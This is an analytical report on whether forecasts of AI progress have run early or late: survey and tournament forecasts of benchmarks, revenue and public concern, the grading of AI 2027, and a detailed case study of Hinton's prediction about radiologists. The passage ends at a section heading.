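The selection argument fails when organisers write their questions before anyone knows the answers and then count every question that resolves. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of this kind on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell in the range that forecasters thought possible. If forecasts are unbiased, about a tenth of outcomes should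 land above the 90th percentile and about a tenth below the 10th. If forecasts run late, too many outcomes will land near the top.

Prieto found no average bias across all 69 questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasts of benchmark progress were too low, while forecasts of computing power and the number of AI papers were too high. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance. Forgotten forecasts can't explain these results, because the analysis counted timid forecasts as well as bold ones.

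Prieto doubts how much the result shows about real-world effects. One of the computing questions used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The remaining questions were about economic indicators, and the error on those was not significant. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The tournament is therefore good evidence that benchmark forecasts ran late in those years, but weak evidence that impact forecasts ran early.

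Fixing the questions does not remove bias in who answers them. The AI Digest, which ran the survey for 2025, recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Such a group should forecast too high on every question, yet its median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. Selection bias can't explain why that forecast was too low, and a more typical group would probably have forecast even less.

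Among the cases discussed below, the objection is strongest against those that are famous because they failed, such as Hinton's forecast about radiologists, company leaders' promises about driverless cars, and their warnings about jobs. Each can show how a particular forecast went wrong, but not that most people expected too much. The objection is much weaker against METR's trial, in which software developers estimated their own speed-up before they started work, and against surveys that put the same questions to economists, AI researchers and the public.

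Even in those surveys, the organisers decide what to ask. Apart from OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks, the survey for 2025 had two questions about AI's wider effects, revenue and public concern. Respondents' forecasts were too low on one and too high on the other. If the organisers had asked only one of these questions, the results would have suggested a clear bias in impact forecasts, and its direction would have depended on which question they asked.

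## When the same people forecast both scores and effects

At the end of 2024, several hundred people used one form to forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion a year later. Because the same people forecast both scores and effects over the same period, neither their professions nor how far ahead they were forecasting can explain a difference between the two sets of errors. If the target view is right, their forecasts should have been too low for scores and too high for effects.

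### The survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey and its respondents. AI Digest kept the survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and promoted it on X, in its newsletter and through its own contacts. Well-known forecasters such as Cotra shared their answers, which may have brought in some of their followers. Of the 421 respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, according to Epoch AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Three quarters of respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

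All the questions were optional, so the group answering each one was nearly but not exactly the same. About 380 people answered the question on RE-Bench and 317 the one on revenue. More than a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Target for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of change foreseen | Ranges containing the outcome |
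|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld, desktop computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 77% |
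| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.66 | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.38% or 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 or 8.9 | 73% |

On average across the five benchmarks, the median forecasts predicted 90% of the actual rise, compared with 70% for Theil's Dutch forecasters. The respondents were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, late on Cybench and OSWorld, and early on SWE-bench Verified. The pattern is similar when the four percentage scores are measured in odds, with forecasts predicting 144% of the actual rise on SWE-bench Verified, 52% on Cybench, 73% on OSWorld and 99% on FrontierMath.

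Some of these outcomes are rough. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, which would make the forecast late. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld, which would make the share 0.85, and later corrected the figure to 72.6%.

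The errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified have particular causes. Many respondents expected AI companies to keep quiet about high Cybench scores, because strong hacking ability would bring scrutiny, so part of their caution was about what companies would publish. Their starting point was also outdated. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% on Cybench for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and his colleagues did not know this and told respondents 35%. Theil's method for outdated starting values raises the share from 0.57 to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, the median of 88% was close to a practical ceiling, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark.

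Respondents missed revenue by more than they missed the average score. The table's 0.66 is forecast growth as a share of actual growth, calculated in logarithms from the $4.7 billion that respondents saw. The share falls to 0.59 if both are measured from the corrected $6.4 billion. Theil's method, which measures forecast growth from $4.7 billion and actual growth from $6.4 billion, gives 0.79. In plain dollars, the share is 0.44 from $4.7 billion and 0.40 from $6.4 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains at most a little over a third of the shortfall.

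Respondents were also too confident about revenue. Their 80% ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average for the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue. The form may have contributed, because it quoted OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025. Someone who started from that figure and added a few billion for the smaller companies would have forecast about $16 billion. Confusion between full-year revenue and annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) probably mattered less. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the annualised figure, two used the full year, and the rest were vague.

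By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem to reach 2%, but it barely moved. The change was so small that the ratio in the table means little, and the gap of about 1.4 percentage points is a better measure. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worry about AI safety to raise the share.

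Revenue came in far above the forecast and the other effect came in below it, so effects don't always fall short of forecasts. The revenue result is the more informative of the two because it belongs to the top right cell of the table in the first section, where the ability view implies a late forecast and the target view implies an early one. The forecast was late, as the ability view implies. But the ability view also implies late forecasts for the benchmarks, and the respondents' benchmark forecasts were close to the actual results.

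Their accuracy on scores may reflect who they were more than how hard scores are to forecast. The group expected human-level AI by about 2030, whereas forecasts from the more mixed expert panel in the section on forecasters ran late on the benchmarks that could be checked. Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about equally well. AI Futures Project staff also did well. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 and Thomas Larsen 16th, and that the staff gained most on Cybench, where progress outran the median forecast, and on public concern, which lagged it. Their worst errors came from expecting too much progress on benchmarks.

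### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

Four other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk rating of its models in each of four areas. These fall between a score and an effect because OpenAI bases the ratings on tests but decides what counts as dangerous.

The median respondent gave a 65% chance of a higher rating for autonomy and 60% for cybersecurity, and both ratings rose. The median for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was 30%, and that rating also rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework. Over the three settled questions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

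The weapons forecast was the clearest underestimate. Epoch AI attributes it mainly to respondents who did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Such help was enough to raise the rating, though Epoch AI thinks many respondents were right to doubt that a model could invent a truly new threat. The grading could easily have gone another way. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unsettled because OpenAI had rewritten its framework, but the year-end results count it as a yes.

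### How one announcement turned a late forecast into an early one

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath combined two large errors in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

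The first group forecast a little over a fifth of the rise from 2% to 40.7%. The second group, starting from 24%, forecast about 1.6 times the rise that remained. Within a few weeks, the same community's forecasts on the same question went from very late to clearly early. The combined median of 40% looks excellent only because the two errors offset each other.

Ho, who wrote the review for Epoch AI, made the same mistake as the second group. In May 2025 he expected the best score to pass 50% by the end of the year, and he had thought 75% reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks he read too much into o3. OpenAI had also measured the 24% itself, and the best score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was about 19%.

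### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024 and finished third. They were too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue. Her revenue forecast of $17 billion has a logarithmic share of 0.69 when measured from her starting figure of $4.5 billion, or 0.85 by Theil's method with the corrected starting figure.

At first she thought she had confused December's annualised revenue with the whole year's, because the companies' total revenue for 2025 was almost exactly $17 billion. Then she realised that she had multiplied the starting figure on the form, and the match was a coincidence. Like the other respondents, she expected too much public concern, so her two forecasts of wider effects also missed in opposite directions. One forecaster proves little about forecasters in general, but she was among the most accurate people in the survey, so poor forecasting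 can't explain her pattern.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* covers more kinds of effect than the survey. Besides benchmark scores and revenue, it forecasts company valuations and how much AI helps AI research. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the forecasts for 2025 using its multiplier for the pace of progress.

| Target | Scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
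| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | From 72% to 85% | 74.5% | About 0.2 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the trajectory | Rapid growth | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.2 |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Uplift in AI research | Higher at the start and rising | Lower at the start and rising | 0.17 |

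The pace for SWE-bench Verified is the 2.5 points that models gained divided by the 13 points in the scenario. It is almost as low as the pace for uplift, so the two worst misses in the table are a benchmark score and a real-world effect. The SWE-bench forecast is a harsh test because it covered only a few months and was for a score near the top of the scale, where progress tends to slow.

The result in the time-horizon row depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the graph that the group published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was well behind the published line but slightly ahead of a central trajectory from the model that the graph was supposed to display.

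Kokotajlo explained in comments on a post by the newsletter Second Thoughts that uplift had grown about as fast as the group expected, and that the low grade comes from the group's lower estimate of the starting level. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the grade rests on an educated guess. The forecast was early, as the target view predicts, but the reason was different: the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already doing. Part of the evidence for this is METR's trial, in which programmers took longer to do their work with AI.

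Revenue and valuation also diverged, though both are financial measures of the same companies. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, while valuation rose at less than half the scenario's pace. By the spring, according to Lifland, revenue had moved further ahead and valuations were about on trend.

The project's headline figure, that progress has run at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, is an average over categories of forecast. Averaging the 15 individual forecasts instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so any single figure for how well the scenario has done depends on how much weight computing power gets.

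### The forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra made numerical forecasts for the end of the year, and the *AI 2027* scenario contains others. None of these forecasts has formally resolved, but later figures already show how several are likely to resolve.

| Target for the end of 2026 | Value around the end of 2025 | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR time horizon at 50% success | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours (Cotra) | About 12 hours (February) |
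| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 (Cotra) | 161 (August) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion (Cotra) | About $131 billion without xAI (October and November) |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | About $20 billion | $55 billion (*AI 2027*) | $81 billion (October) |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion | $2.5 trillion (*AI 2027*) | $1.25–1.4 trillion sought (November) |
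| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% (Cotra) | No rise (August) |

Revenue has already passed Cotra's forecast, with weeks left in the year. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October in a securities filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November. If December revenue is no lower, Cotra predicted at most 88% of the growth on a log scale. That error is small, and revenue would be well within her range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

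She described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her best guess for the year before, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion, which was closer to the actual figure.

Adding the two companies' revenues together is not quite sound. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) notes that they may not measure revenue in the same way. Annualised figures can also overstate a company's revenue if they are based on one good month. OpenAI's figure, at least, appears to be accurate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives actual revenue for July to September, and four such quarters make $40 billion, the same as the annualised figure that Axios reported in August.

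Revenue forecasts may not keep running late. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October or November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, so the people with the best data forecast growth too early. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew sevenfold in the first seven months of the year, to $65 billion, and then by about a quarter in the next three. At that rate it would grow about 2.4-fold in a year, well below the fivefold to sevenfold growth that the AI Futures Project assumed in August. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*). Three months are too few to establish a trend, but a forecast that extended the growth rate up to July would already be too high.

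Cotra's forecast for time horizons ran late, while the one in *AI 2027* may turn out to be early. Cotra gave a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours, but by February she was guessing more than 100. In a central trajectory for the *AI 2027* scenario, the horizon reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's figure for the Mythos preview in May was 3.1 hours on that stricter measure, so the horizon had to double about every six weeks for the rest of the year to match the scenario. METR's tasks may be too short to show whether horizons have grown that fast.

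People who bet on the same quantity expected faster growth than Cotra did. Her forecast of 24 hours implied a doubling about every five months. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, people bet play money on one of AI Digest's survey questions for 2026, and the early odds put the median just under four months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks in one number, is the broadest score target here. Cotra expected it to gain 15 points over the year. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put it at 161 in August, a gain of seven points, about two fewer than an even pace would have brought. Early odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* centred on about 172, which would require even faster progress. Stronger models have come out since August, so the gap may have closed. As of August, though, Cotra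 was slightly early on this index and late on another measure of ability.

The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. At that rate, seven points should have multiplied revenue by about 2.9. Between the end of 2025 and the end of July, the leader's revenue rose 3.25 times, from about $20 billion to $65 billion, although Anthropic had replaced OpenAI as the leader. The 15 points Cotra forecast would have taken the leading company alone to about $200 billion, nearly twice the revenue she forecast for three companies together. Her score and revenue forecasts, which she made on the same day, therefore did not fit each other.

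The project doesn't expect the rule to hold exactly, because revenue also depends on how much computing power companies devote to customers and how much they charge. But the close link fits the ability view better than it fits a strict divide between tests and the world. Much of the revenue growth comes from coding, a digital skill that is easy to check. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". A benchmark index would track sales of such products far better than it would track the number of surgeons or lorry drivers.

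Cotra expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to double to 2%, and the AI Futures Project also forecast a rise, but the poll showed neither increase. For a second year, forecasters underestimated what customers would pay and overestimated public concern, at least as this poll measures it.

### A longer record with more kinds of prediction

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, covers more of the ways AI could matter than surveys with two questions about effects. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

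An analysis of the predictions up to 2024 scored them by subject, with half credit for partial hits. Predictions about industry, meaning adoption, products and company behaviour, did best at 75%. Policy, biology, safety and media each scored 67%, and research 63%. Hardware scored 44%. Investment and geopolitics scored 38%, with only four graded predictions each. The publishers conclude that they are better at forecasting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do.

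Industry's top result is not clear evidence against the target view, because the subjects do not match the kinds of target. Adoption falls under industry, but so do a prediction that start-ups would raise money and one that self-driving cars would stay mostly in research. When the individual predictions are sorted by target, using the wording and verdicts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), those about benchmarks and games were hits more often than those about adoption. Seven concern performance on a benchmark or a game, and six of those were hits. Roughly eleven concern whether people or firms would use, buy, watch or listen to something, and of those six were hits, one was a partial hit and four were misses.

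All four of those misses predicted events too early. One forecast was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and another was that a video game generated in real time would be the most watched on the streaming site Twitch. This record, which nobody assembled to test the target view, gives it some support. But it contains few forecasts, and the publishers grade their own. One of the six benchmark hits was a forecast that a much smaller model would match the best score on the image test ImageNet, although the model scored 89.5% against 90.9%.

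The form of the predictions also affects which errors can appear. Nearly all of them name an event that will happen within twelve months. A prediction like this is correct if the event happens at any point in that time and early if it doesn't, so there is almost no way for it to be late. Of the 23 misses, 22 named an event that had not happened by the deadline. The exception was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, when it more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. A record like this can be used to compare how often different kinds of forecast come true, but the forecasts would look early overall even if the forecasters were too cautious on average.

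Many of the misses came true later. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which was a miss after twelve months but came true soon afterwards.

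A delay of one to three years is long for a forecast with a twelve-month deadline, but short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The surveys for 2025 and 2026 have the same short horizon. They can show that a forecast of next December's revenue was off by half, but they can't yet test a respondent's belief that AI will replace most office work by 2030, even if she forecast FrontierMath scores accurately.

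## Radiology: high scores and growing employment

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The ten-year deadline has just passed, so the forecast can now be checked against a decade of evidence rather than a one-year survey.

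The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction lay within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it. The advice makes sense only with a second forecast, that hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists. Training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have qualified at about the time of Hinton's first deadline, with a whole career still ahead.

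People have read the first forecast in different ways. In the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, a contributor takes it to mean that by November 2026 AI could replace radiologists completely, legal requirements aside. In Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton remembered forecasting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans. His 2016 forecast was narrower, because AI could do better than radiologists while radiologists went on reading every scan.

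The narrow version can be checked with tests. It belongs in the bottom left cell of the table in the first section, where the target view implies a late forecast and the ability view implies an early one.

### Beating radiologists on a test

A year after Hinton spoke, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a neural network that scored higher than the average of four radiologists at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. The network learned from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, which a program had labelled by searching the written reports. The four Stanford radiologists, who had 4 to 28 years of experience, each labelled the 420 X-rays used in the test.

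The researchers had no confirmed diagnoses, so they compared each of the five readers, four radiologists and CheXNet, with the other four. Their measure, F1, combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that a reader finds, and a perfect reader scores 1. CheXNet scored 0.435, above the radiologists' average of 0.387 but below the best radiologist's 0.442. The scores were low because the radiologists often disagreed with one another. CheXNet matched the panel's opinions slightly better than the average radiologist did, which is a weaker achievement than being right more often. Neither CheXNet nor the radiologists saw the patient's history or an X-ray taken from the side, and up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view.

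If "better than radiologists" means beating their average on a test like this, AI did so in one year, and Hinton's five-year forecast was late, as the target view implies.

In a later, larger test, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) compared an AI model with 227 professional radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them, measured against the combined judgement of five chest specialists with at least ten years of experience. The researcher Deena Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that several companies now sell products that, in benchmark tests, detect hundreds of diseases faster and more accurately than radiologists do.

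Human scores also vary widely. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, 26 radiologists who had recently passed the real examination each took ten mock versions, which were probably harder than the real one. They passed four on average, with individual results ranging from one to nine. A system can therefore score higher than some qualified radiologists and lower than others.

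### The same models at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a rebuilt version of CheXNet on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured the chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without it, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

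The researchers could partly explain the drop. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined test. So the model got part of its score by recognising the hospital, which did not help in Indiana. When the researchers balanced the data so that both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on X-rays from the original two. The sepsis tool in the first section had a similar flaw, since it used a doctor's earlier decision to prescribe antibiotics.

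Mousa writes that a tool's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at other hospitals, but typical losses are smaller. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of studies mostly from before 2020, compares performance on internal and outside data in 77 cases. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* describes a Johns Hopkins review of 86 algorithms, of which more than 80% did worse on outside data and 24% did worse by more than 10%. A good tool can still be useful after a typical loss, but a hospital cannot know beforehand how large the loss will be, so it has to test each tool on its own patients.

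Ordinary patients' scans are also harder to read than those in test sets. Mousa explains that developers usually choose scans with an unambiguous diagnosis and leave out blurred or badly angled images. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that avoided such selection. Louis Plesner and his colleagues ran four commercial tools on 2,040 consecutive chest X-rays from four Danish hospitals, where the patients' median age was 72. The tools found between 72% and 91% of cases of airspace disease, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and Plesner called this comparable to radiologists. But when a tool reported airspace disease, it was wrong five or six times out of ten. When the tools reported a collapsed lung, they were right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for radiologists.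 The tools did worse when a patient had several problems at once.

Most products are also designed to answer only one question about one type of image. Mousa writes that tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the models but cover only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Rarer conditions lack the thousands of examples that training requires. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because the staples leave bright streaks on the image.

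Hinton's five-year date was too early for reading scans in general. His ten-year date is harder to judge, because most of this evidence is from 2023 or before, and newer models that combine images and text may cover far more conditions. According to a 2026 overview in Knowable Magazine, AI now reads some images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. Hinton told Big Technology in June that he had been "way early".

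The forecast was late for one disease on selected X-rays and early for all diseases on everyone's X-rays. Both errors are about what AI can do, since neither depends on whether a hospital bought it. A chest X-ray benchmark is closer to the top row of the table than it first appeared, because it leaves out most of what makes the work hard.

### Two generations of mammography software

Breast screening has the longest clinical record. In 1998 American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which doctors with the software did better than doctors alone. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists about $7 extra for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using the software on about 74% of the country's mammograms.

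According to Mousa, researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Other researchers pooled many studies and found that the software led clinics to call back 10% more women without detecting more cancers, whereas a second human reader found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

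Part of the problem was how doctors used the software. In a 2004 trial, specialists reading with its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group reading the same films without them found 68%. Many seemed to take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film was clear. The software itself was also weak because it followed fixed rules and could not learn from examples, according to a 2017 New Yorker article quoted on a radiologists' forum (IDWick, 2017, *Interesting New Yorker article about Deep-Learning, Medicine and Radiology*).

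Newer software, which learns from examples, has done much better. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 on a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. The medical news site ecancer reported that earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

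That saving comes from a system in which two people normally read each mammogram. A 44% cut leaves about 1.1 human readings per mammogram, so the AI mostly replaced the second reader. A clinic that uses only one reader has less reading to save. The trial is strong evidence that AI can improve screening, but it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it can't show that AI alone is better.

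Medicine is not always slow to adopt new tools. American clinics took up the earlier software within about a decade, although it was of little value, because an insurer paid them to. They lacked a better model, and the Swedish result suggests that a better model is why the newer software was more useful.

### Posts, pay and vacancies

Hinton's advice on training radiologists was more clearly wrong than his forecast about scans. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. In Theil's terms, this was a turning-point error, because the advice implied that the number would fall and it rose. Hinton gave no figure, so the size of the error cannot be calculated.

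Pay and vacancies suggest that hospitals wanted to hire even more radiologists. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa gives $520,000, which is consistent if her figure is for 2024. That is 48% more than in 2015, though part of the rise is inflation. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open posts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. If the country had stopped training radiologists for one year, there would be roughly a sixth more vacancies today.

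The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, is the best-known example, but it is not typical. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that Mayo had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. The department has 40 people building AI tools, one of which measures the volume of a kidney instantly and saves the radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. Few hospitals could afford such a team, and Mayo's growth is far above the national figure.

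The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to keep growing. Its rather cautious forecast is 5% more jobs between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to the CNN report *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

None of this shows that AI created the jobs. The population has aged and more Americans have health insurance, so the demand for scans would have risen without AI. Many radiologists have hardly used AI. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying or deploying it reported a high degree of success.

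Gans argues that radiologists were an early warning of what AI would do to jobs, and that because they are still employed, people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. But for most of the decade AI could not read scans in general as well as a radiologist, so the growth in radiology jobs is poor evidence about what will happen once it can.

### How Hinton explained the error

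Hinton began to qualify the forecast within months. In the New Yorker article, he repeated it, then said that radiologists would move from perceptual work to "far more cognitive things". The New Republic reports that he later said AI was another 10 or 15 years from matching radiologists. In 2025 he told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. But if he meant only image analysis, his advice to stop training radiologists doesn't follow.

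He has given several reasons for the mistake. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had been wrong by "about a factor of three", partly because he underestimated how conservative medicine is. The figure was approximate, but it would turn five years into fifteen and move the date to 2031. In June 2026 he told Big Technology that demand for scans had grown as radiologists became faster. He also said he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a job where he only interpreted scans.

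Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases. Asked whether there will be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know. He has in effect postponed the first forecast and given up the second.

Some people closer to the work made better forecasts at the time. On the 2017 forum, one poster with 15 years' experience of neural networks suggested that AI might raise the number of scans enough to be "a wash" for jobs. Gans and his co-authors listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, including choosing the image and overriding the machine. At a debate on 30 November 2016, described in RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016), other experts' predictions ranged from replacement within 20 years to no replacement at all. Radiologists also had a reason to hope Hinton was wrong, so their accuracy gives only modest support to the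 view that forecasters' backgrounds matter.

### Which obstacles a better model would remove

The counterfactual question from the first section helps sort the causes of the delay. Here, a better model means one that reads scans as well and as reliably as radiologists, with law, staffing and demand unchanged.

| Obstacle | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls at other hospitals | Yes |
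| Rare conditions and unusual images | Yes |
| A separate tool for each finding | Yes |
| The tool does not know the patient's history | Partly, because privacy rules restrict the data |
| Regulators' conditions for use without a doctor | Only in part |
| Insurers' and Medicare's requirement for a doctor | No |
| The radiologist's other duties | No |
| Rising demand for scans | No |

The first three are missing abilities. Clinical history is a mixed case. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists read X-rays better when they had the patient's history, and that developers struggle to obtain such records for training because of privacy law and practical difficulties. A more capable model could use the records, but someone would have to give it access to them.

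How quickly regulators approve a tool depends partly on the quality of its model and partly on the approval process. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a tool that assists a doctor onto the market if it performs as well as existing ones. For a tool that works without a doctor, the developer must also show that it will reject scans it can't interpret reliably, which would be easier with a better model. However, Mousa notes that developers need new approval each time they retrain a model, so products lag behind the best systems. René Vidal, who teaches engineering and radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN that development, clinical testing and approval could take around eight years. At that pace, a product begun when CheXNet appeared would have reached hospitals in about 2025, after Hinton's first deadline.

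Insurance is a clearer example of an obstacle outside the model. Malpractice insurers fear that a single software fault could injure patients at every hospital that uses the model, so even a model that makes no more mistakes than a radiologist would worry them. Mousa quotes standard terms that cover only readings a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

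A few products have overcome these obstacles. IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, without a doctor. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with this damage, it must stop if the picture is poor, and its maker compensates clinics for errors when they follow the instructions. Regulators and insurers can adapt when a task is narrow and a company is willing to accept the risk. This suggests that AI did not take over the reading of most scans by 2021 mainly because it lacked the necessary abilities. Even if AI had read every scan perfectly, the employment forecast would have had another problem.

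### How much work would AI save?

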